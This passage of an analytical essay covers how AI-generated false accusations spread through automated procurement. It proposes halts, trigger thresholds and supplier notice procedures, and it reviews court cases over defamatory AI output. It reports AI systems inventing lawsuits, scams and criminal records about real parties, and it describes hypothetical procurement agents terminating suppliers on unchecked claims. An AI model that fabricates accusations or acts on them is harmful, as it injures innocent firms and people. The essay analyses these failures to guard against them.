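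The market-wide trading halts on four days in March 2020 in the US don't settle the question either. A study by the exchanges found no magnet effect, because after each halt the index fell past 7% and stopped falling between 8% and 12.2% down. That is weak evidence, since the theory is about how fast prices fall before a halt, not where they end up. The SEC made the rules permanent and found that the halts had caused no apparent harm, but it called the evidence that they had calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, when there was almost no earlier trading to compare, and prices usually become calmer as the day goes on anyway.

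In purchasing, firms that give credit have the most reason to rush. If the castings supplier knew that a third cut in the valve maker's credit would freeze everyone's terms, it would want to be among the first three. This temptation grows with the length of the freeze. The supplier delivers $10,000 of castings a day and is already owed $600,000. If the valve maker stopped paying, a two-day freeze could increase the supplier's loss by as much as $20,000, and a 30-day freeze by as much as $300,000. Few suppliers would damage a good customer to avoid losing another $20,000, but many would to avoid losing another $300,000.

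### Halts for procurement agents

Each of the exchanges' devices has a rough equivalent in purchasing, but they differ in who can see that the limit has been reached.

| Device | Closest equivalent in trading | Trigger | Who can see the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on severe actions per day | Pre-trade risk limit | The agent's own terminations, rejections and credit cuts | The buyer |
| Delay before termination | Five-second pause | Any decision to terminate | The buyer, and the supplier if the buyer gives notice |
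| Joint halt | Price band | Several buyers act against one firm on the same day | A shared platform and sometimes the firm, but no single buyer |
| Human release | Reopening procedure | A delay or halt is due to end | The buyer's reviewer |
| Restoration of earlier terms | Cancellation of trades | A primary record disproves the claim | Anyone who checks the record |

Five seconds was enough for trading programs to reset, but a supplier needs longer to answer a question, so a delay of five working days before a termination is more realistic. One of the valve maker's customers would normally buy about $5,000 of valves in that time, and could hold the order if the accusation concerned safety. The buyer therefore loses little by waiting and has time for every check, including asking the firm. The full delay can't apply to a confirmed sanctions match, because the law may forbid the next payment.

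A termination should stay on hold until a named person releases it, and should lapse if nobody does. Market halts end on a timer, but a timer here would only delay a mistaken termination if nobody reviewed it. A $250,000 account could end because a reviewer was on holiday and didn't answer an email. The reviewer should also have to note which primary record they consulted, because a single "approve" button would be as easy to click as the one that dismissed Bloomberg's warnings about unknown senders. Under this rule, a busy company will sometimes keep a bad supplier because nobody reviewed the file.

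Restoring the earlier terms is simple for a ranking, a credit limit or a place on an approved list, if the buyer kept a record of them. It is harder if the buyer has since given the order to another valve maker, which did nothing wrong and may already have bought the steel. The exchanges had the same problem with the other party to a cancelled trade. A buyer can avoid much of this problem by announcing in advance which changes it will reverse and how long it will have to do so, so that the replacement supplier knows its first order is provisional.

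The joint halt is the only device that deals directly with 40 customers acting at once, and it is the hardest to build. An exchange can see every trade in a stock, but no customer of the valve maker can see what the other 39 are doing. A company that runs purchasing software for many buyers might see several of them, as might a credit insurer or the operator of a shared supplier database. The valve maker itself may see more, because it knows when a customer leaves, although not when an agent lowers its ranking from second to ninth. But it would want a halt whether or not the accusation was true, so its report could prompt someone to count the terminations but shouldn't be accepted in place of a count.

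Collecting the data also raises legal problems. Some of the valve maker's customers probably compete with one another, and what each buys, and from whom, is confidential. Competition authorities are wary of rivals that exchange such information. If the customers agreed to stop buying from a firm, or to resume, this could look like a boycott or a cartel. An independent operator might reduce the risk. Each agent would send it only the supplier's registration number and the type of action, and the operator would send back only an instruction to pause. Each buyer would then review the case and decide alone. Whether this would be legal depends on the country and the details.

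A buyer that receives an instruction to pause can infer that several others have acted against the valve maker, and an agent that tends to copy other buyers may lower the firm's score for that reason. The halt would then worsen the cascade it was meant to interrupt. One solution is to send the instruction only to the code that blocks terminations, and never to the model that scores suppliers.

Lifting a halt needs the same care, as the repeated halts of 2015 suggest. If the operator lifted it without adding any information, all 40 agents would still have the same false claim and could act on it again within minutes. The operator should first send every buyer the result of the check, such as a dated search of the right court's docket.

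### How many buyers should trigger a halt?

Suppose that each of the valve maker's 40 customers has a 0.1% chance of dropping it on any given day, for ordinary and unrelated reasons. The chance that exactly k of them do so on the same day is

P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k customers out of 40. There are 9,880 ways to choose three, so P(3) is about 0.0000095. Adding the much smaller chances of four or more gives 0.0000096, or about once in 100,000 days. That sounds like a safe trigger, but an operator would watch many suppliers. The last column assumes 10,000 of them, each with 40 customers.

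| Trigger: customers lost on one day | How often chance sets it off for one supplier | False halts across 10,000 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Once in 1,300 days | Seven or eight a day |
| Three or more | Once in 104,000 days | One every ten days |
| Four or more | Once in 11 million days | One every 1,100 days |

A trigger of three halts automated action before the valve maker has lost a tenth of its customers and gives reviewers a manageable number of false alarms, whereas a trigger of two would produce too many for them to handle.

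The assumed rate of 0.1% a day is on the high side, since about 22% of customers would leave within 250 working days. At 0.02% a day, which is close to the 5% a year in the earlier example, three customers would leave on the same day by chance only about once in 13 million days. An operator would have to measure the real rate before choosing a trigger.

The trigger has to vary with the number of customers a firm has. For a supplier with five customers, a trigger of three lost customers would go off only after most of them had left. A supplier with 4,000 customers would lose four on an average day, so the same trigger would go off on about three days out of four. It would need a trigger of about 16 to keep false alarms about as rare as the valve maker's. The exchanges made a similar mistake when they set their first limits in points, because a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage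 change as share prices rose.

A daily count also misses a steady loss. If two customers left every day, the valve maker would have none left after 20 days, and the trigger would never go off. A second trigger, set at seven customers lost in a month of 20 working days, would go off on the fourth day. At the 0.1% rate, it would add about one false halt every eight months across the 10,000 suppliers, if the operator counted by calendar month.

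These calculations show only that a cluster is unlikely to be a coincidence, not whether the customers left because of a false claim or because the firm is in real trouble, which also makes customers leave together. Suppose that in a year false stories set off the trigger for 20 of the 10,000 suppliers and real trouble sets it off for 50. Chance would add about 24 halts, for a total of about 94, and slightly more than half of these would involve firms that their customers were right to leave. A halt therefore justifies only a review, not the conclusion that the firm is innocent.

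### Wirecard

German regulators once stopped hostile trading against Wirecard, an electronic payments company that turned out not to deserve the protection. Wirecard had a long history of facing allegations and denying them. From late January 2019, the press published new accusations, and its share price fell sharply within about two weeks. Some investors were selling short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

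Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in Wirecard, and increases in existing ones, from 18 February to 18 April, according to its *Wirecard AG* (2019). It said that short sellers had profited from attacks on the company in 2008 and 2016, helped by negative press reports. The share price soared when the ban was announced, according to Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock* (2019). BaFin also pursued Wirecard's critics and instigated criminal charges against them, according to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*.

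Wirecard collapsed in 2020. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) examines the alleged fraud and the role of the German regulator, BaFin. FX News Group reported in *ESMA detects problems in German supervision of Wirecard* that the European Securities and Markets Authority later found deficiencies in Germany's supervision of the company, some of which concerned BaFin's independence.

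BaFin's suspicion was plausible, because a smear campaign and the exposure of a fraud both look like a burst of bad press and hostile trading. The short sellers would gain if Wirecard's share price fell, which gave them a motive to lie but also a motive, which few other people had, to search for real fraud. Their motives were therefore a poor guide to whether the accusations were true, and the better course was to examine Wirecard's accounts and ask its banks how much money it really had.

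A joint halt on terminations could similarly protect a dishonest supplier, because it too blocks only hostile actions. Keeping the halt short limits the damage. The valve maker's 40 customers together buy about $40,000 of valves a day. If the test certificates were forged, a halt of five working days would expose them to up to $200,000 of suspect valves, while one as long as BaFin's ban would expose them to about $1.7 million. Customers who use the valves where a failure would be dangerous should be free to pause their orders throughout the halt, even though this weakens the protection for an honest firm.

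BaFin's ban also ended on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had settled the accusations. In purchasing, a halt should end as soon as someone has checked the claim, and if it expires before the check is finished, each buyer should decide on the evidence it has. A halt also should not count in the supplier's favour. Some investors may have bought Wirecard's shares because they thought the ban meant the regulator disbelieved the accusations, although the price could also have risen because fewer people could bet against it. An agent that raised the valve maker's score because of a halt would be treating a pause for checking as a finding that the claim was false.

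## Who answers for the harm, and how is an error corrected?

Suppose a customer ends the valve maker's $250,000 account because an AI system made up a lawsuit against the firm in a summary. The valve maker could sue whoever made the claim, the company whose software or database repeated it, or the customer. It would also want the claim corrected quickly, because winning in court three years later would do little about the customers it is losing in the meantime.

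The person who made the false claim is the obvious defendant but may be impossible to find. Nobody identified the people who forged the Vinci press release. When software builds a false claim out of true reports about other firms, as Wolf River Electric alleges, no person made the claim, because the journalists behind those reports published nothing false.

### The Munich ruling

In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for a false claim of this kind. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and one of its companies. In January someone searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered "yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described the supposed scam, advised victims on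 what to do, and linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overviews later changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. But the court found that the old claims could return, since the text varied and Google had not given a binding promise to stop. On 28 May it issued an injunction with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

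German courts had previously treated search engines leniently. An operator can't check the whole web, so it has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. LG München I gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- Google's software had written an answer in its own words and with its own structure, and some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google controls the software and can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone.
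- People can use the internet without Overviews, whereas they can hardly do so without search results.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, so they would have had little protection if Google were not responsible either.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

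Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. It produced customer reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, but the court said anonymous reviews did not prove the claims. The publishers lost on a statement that they worked with a debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

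Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal, according to So. Google also repeated the argument that people can check the sources themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The appeal court may reject the theory, and other courts may limit it. Beckmann (2026) reports that four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court held that Google only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content in AI summaries. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the Berlin case was a trademark dispute about perfume and depended on whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication.

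The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault to get the Munich injunction. But the injunction only orders Google to stop, and does not compensate them for any sales they lost.

### Two American cases

OpenAI won the first American case of this type to produce a detailed ruling. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, describes how the journalist Fred Riehl received a false answer from ChatGPT that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him without a trial, for three independent reasons:

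1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about errors, and the answer contained contradictions. Riehl himself doubted it and established within 90 minutes that it was false.
2. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
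3. Walters admitted that the claim hadn't harmed him.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps to prevent invented answers can't have acted with actual malice. That would be broad protection, since every large AI company takes some steps. But the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Lambert points out that the case doesn't settle what happens when many people read a claim, a reader believes it, the victim complains to the AI company, or the victim can prove a financial loss. Wolf River Electric's suit raises at least two of these questions.

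In July 2026 a Delaware judge let a stronger case go forward. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss a suit by a conservative activist over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as being about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but Starbuck cites Bard's statements only as background.)

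Starbuck is also a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. He says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements. Adams held that if the right people at Google received these warnings and did nothing, this could support his case. She hadn't seen the letters, and at this stage Delaware law requires only that a claim could conceivably succeed. She made no finding that the statements were false or that Google had acted with malice, and left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later.

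Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He says that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. If the chatbot generates false claims about Starbuck, these statements may well be false too. Adams accepted the allegations for now because she could not rule them out.

Written complaints helped the plaintiffs in Munich and Delaware, so the valve maker should send the AI company the exact false sentence, the search that produced it and a dated search of the court docket. The firm would probably have an easier case than Starbuck, because an American firm that isn't a public figure usually has to prove only carelessness.

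None of these cases involved a claim that only software had read, and TransUnion v. Ramirez left that situation open too. The Georgia ruling depended on how a reasonable person would understand ChatGPT's answer and its warnings, but a procurement agent may copy the answer and leave out the warnings. The agent's logs could show what it read and what it did next, which is hard to prove when the reader is human. But the buyer holds those logs, and the valve maker might have to sue to see them.

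### Companies that sell data

A business can also sue a company that sells false information about it. In 1976 the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A former Greenmoss employee had filed, and a 17-year-old whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to read court records mistakenly attributed the filing to Greenmoss. Greenmoss learned of the report from its bank the same day.

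About a week later Dun & Bradstreet sent the five subscribers a correction, but it refused to tell Greenmoss who they were, so Greenmoss couldn't reassure them itself or find out whether they had told anyone else. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that Greenmoss could receive these damages without proving actual malice, because a private credit report was not a matter of public concern.

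Winning such a case can still be difficult. Many American states give credit agencies some protection when they report to subscribers in good faith, and a firm can sue only if it finds out about the report. Greenmoss found out because its bank happened to mention it.

### The buyer

A private buyer can usually drop a supplier for a bad reason or no reason, as long as it honors its contracts and doesn't break laws such as those against discrimination and cartels. If the customer has been placing a separate order each month, it can stop. The valve maker has no right to the next order, so it generally has no claim even if the customer was careless.

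If the customer has contracted to buy for a year and cancels over a fraud that never happened, it has probably broken the contract, even if it honestly believed the claim. It would then owe the valve maker the profit lost. But many contracts let the buyer leave without giving a reason, often after a notice period. With 30 days' notice, the valve maker could count on only about $21,000 of further sales.

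American sales law already contains something like a hold. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer with reasonable grounds for doubt can demand assurance in writing that the seller will perform. Until the buyer receives it, the buyer can suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable. If the seller doesn't give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the buyer can treat the contract as broken. Under the code's official commentary, a report of defective goods from an apparently trustworthy source is normally enough to justify the demand. So even a false report can justify a pause, but the seller gets a chance to answer it.

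French law goes further and requires written notice before a company ends an established business relationship, even when no contract commits it to future orders. The length of the notice depends partly on how long the relationship has lasted.

A buyer that passes the accusation on takes a greater legal risk. If its agent writes "forged certificates" in a supplier's entry in a shared database, the buyer has published the claim and could itself be sued for defamation.

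Procurement law gives public authorities less freedom. In the EU, they can exclude a bidder only on grounds set out in law, and a bidder accused of misconduct can show what it has done to put things right. Authorities must give losing bidders reasons, and for larger contracts they must normally wait at least ten days before signing so that a bidder can challenge the decision. In the US, a firm facing debarment from federal contracts receives the reasons and has 30 days to respond, although the ban on new contracts already applies during that time. In a 1980 case about a dairy supplier to the military, a federal appeals court ruled that officials could not repeatedly deny a firm contracts over its supposed lack of integrity without telling it of the charge.

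If a city's procurement agent rejects the valve maker because of a false claim, the firm has a fair chance of finding out why. It has no right to learn the reason if the buyer is an ordinary manufacturer.

### Rights that protect people but not companies

People have much better rights than companies when someone holds false information about them. The main laws are the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe.

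| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Individuals | Individuals |
| Finding out about a bad decision | A lender or employer that relied on a report must tell the person and name the credit bureau | The person can ask for an explanation of an automated decision |
| Time allowed for a dispute | 30 days, or 45 in some cases | One month, or three for complex requests |
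| Use of the information during the dispute | The bureau can usually go on reporting it | The person can demand restrictions on its use |
| Correction to earlier recipients | The person can have it sent to those who received a report in the past six months, or two years for jobs | The organisation must tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The American law doesn't cover a report on the valve maker, although it can cover a report on the owner's personal credit.

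Under a 2022 FTC order, when a business disputes information in its file, Dun & Bradstreet must either investigate free of charge or delete the information. The FTC had accused the company of misleading businesses about a product that was supposed to help them improve their credit files, and of failing to give them a clear and reliable way to correct errors. The order doesn't bind other data companies, and the FTC based it on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices, so businesses gained no new right to corrections from those companies.

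In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR restricts such decisions and generally lets people ask for a human review.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a copy of a complicated formula wasn't enough. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

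If the phone company had refused the valve maker instead, the valve maker would have had none of these rights. LG München I confirmed that the publishers couldn't rely on the GDPR because they were not natural persons. It also found that the EU's AI Act offered them, at most, a complaint to a regulator. A sole trader is a natural person, so a self-employed fitter could have better rights than the company that supplies her valves.

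There is no strong reason to deny companies all rights. The GDPR rests partly on privacy, which matters less for a company, but staff can lose their jobs because of a false record about their employer. EU lawmakers have already given businesses some protection. A 2019 regulation required online marketplaces that connect sellers with consumers to give reasons for suspending a seller, and normally 30 days' notice before removing one. That regulation would not help a valve maker that sells to factories rather than consumers.

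### A procedure for suppliers

A company can adopt a correction procedure without waiting for a new law. For a customer of the valve maker, it could work like this:

1. Before the agent terminates an account, rejects a firm over an accusation or reports the accusation to others, it writes to the firm.
2. The notice gives the exact claim, where and when the agent found it, the registration number it matched and the action it proposes.
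3. The firm has five working days to reply, and a named person at the buyer has five more to decide.
4. The proposed action waits until then. Ordinary orders continue unless the accusation is serious enough to justify a hold.
5. If the claim is false, the buyer restores the earlier terms and sends a correction to everyone who received the claim from it.

The source of a claim matters as much as the claim itself. The Munich publishers, for example, could have rebutted the Overview in minutes by pointing out that the law firm's article was about someone else.

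The consumer deadline of 30 days is too long for a supplier. If all 40 customers held their orders for 30 days, they would delay more than $800,000 of the valve maker's sales. A hold of five working days would delay $200,000. The buyer also needs a deadline, because an honest firm that replies on the first day gains little if nobody reads the reply for a month.

The procedure doesn't require a notice every time an agent changes a ranking, because a large company's agents might do this thousands of times a day. But a supplier can also lose an order because of a lower ranking, so the buyer could let suppliers look up any accusation on file about them, much as people can request their credit reports.

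Corrections need to go directly to everyone who received the false claim. Suppose the customer's agent passes the claim to a supplier database, which passes it to a credit insurer, which passes it to the castings supplier. If each forwards a correction 80% of the time, the correction reaches the castings supplier only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To send corrections directly, each organisation has to record who received the claim from it. If the list of recipients is confidential, as Dun & Bradstreet's was, an independent operator could send the corrections without showing the list to the firm.

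Each recipient should also store the correction under the firm's registration number, together with the claim it disproves. Deleting the false entry isn't enough because software can generate the same text again, as the Munich court recognised, and an agent with no record of the correction would treat the repeated claim as new evidence.

### Fraudsters, costs and whistleblowers

A notice can warn a guilty supplier, which might then destroy records, forge a reply or rush out bad goods before the customer stops paying. This is a serious risk when the accusation is secret, but many accusations aren't. In the earlier screening example, the docket search appeared to confirm lawsuits against about 91 of the 585 flagged suppliers, and about 86 of those lawsuits were real. Those 86 firms presumably already know about the lawsuits, so they would learn little from a notice.

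If the accusation is secret, the buyer can save its evidence and hold new orders and any payments it may lawfully withhold before notifying the firm. Sometimes it shouldn't send a notice. For instance, anti-money-laundering laws forbid banks to tell customers about certain reports of suspicion, and the police may ask a buyer to keep quiet. A named person should approve each exception, and the buyer should notify the firm once the reason for secrecy has passed.

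The cost is probably modest if the agent checks the primary record first. Suppose each of the 91 notices takes two hours of staff time at $60 an hour, or about $11,000 in total. About five of the 91 firms are innocent. Under the costs assumed earlier, terminating those five accounts would cost the buyer $100,000, while holding their orders would cost $25,000. The procedure therefore saves the buyer about $64,000 if all five firms can show that the lawsuits concern someone else. If none of them can, the buyer loses about $36,000 by using the procedure, although the firms still get a hearing.

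Companies that publish or sell information could face a heavier burden. If every mistake brings a lawsuit, they may leave out true warnings as well as false ones. Google told the Munich court that liability could make AI in search unworkable, but offered no evidence. Liability seems more likely to have a narrower effect. Some of the publishers' customers really had complained online, and an AI company that must be able to prove every damaging statement might leave such complaints out of its summaries. Clearly attributing the complaints to reviewers could reduce the legal risk, but might not satisfy every court.

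Bloomberg made a similar objection when the French regulator fined it over the Vinci hoax. One compromise is to make companies pay damages mainly when they ignore a specific complaint or skip an easy check, and otherwise require them only to correct the error promptly. The drawback is that the firm harmed by the false claim would bear any losses from before it complained, which could be most of them.

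Dishonest firms can also misuse a right of correction. A supplier with a real fraud case against it could dispute the same entry every week until the data company gives up and deletes it. The data company should therefore be free to reject a repeated dispute that contains no new evidence. It also shouldn't delete a true court record just because the firm objects.

Whistleblowers need separate protection. If an employee of a valve maker tells a customer that colleagues are forging test certificates, she could lose her job if the customer's notice to the firm reveals her as the source. Leaving out her name may not protect her if only three people work in the test room. The customer could instead have a laboratory test a sample of the valves and send the firm the results. This costs more than forwarding the accusation, but it gives an honest firm something specific to answer without exposing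 the employee.
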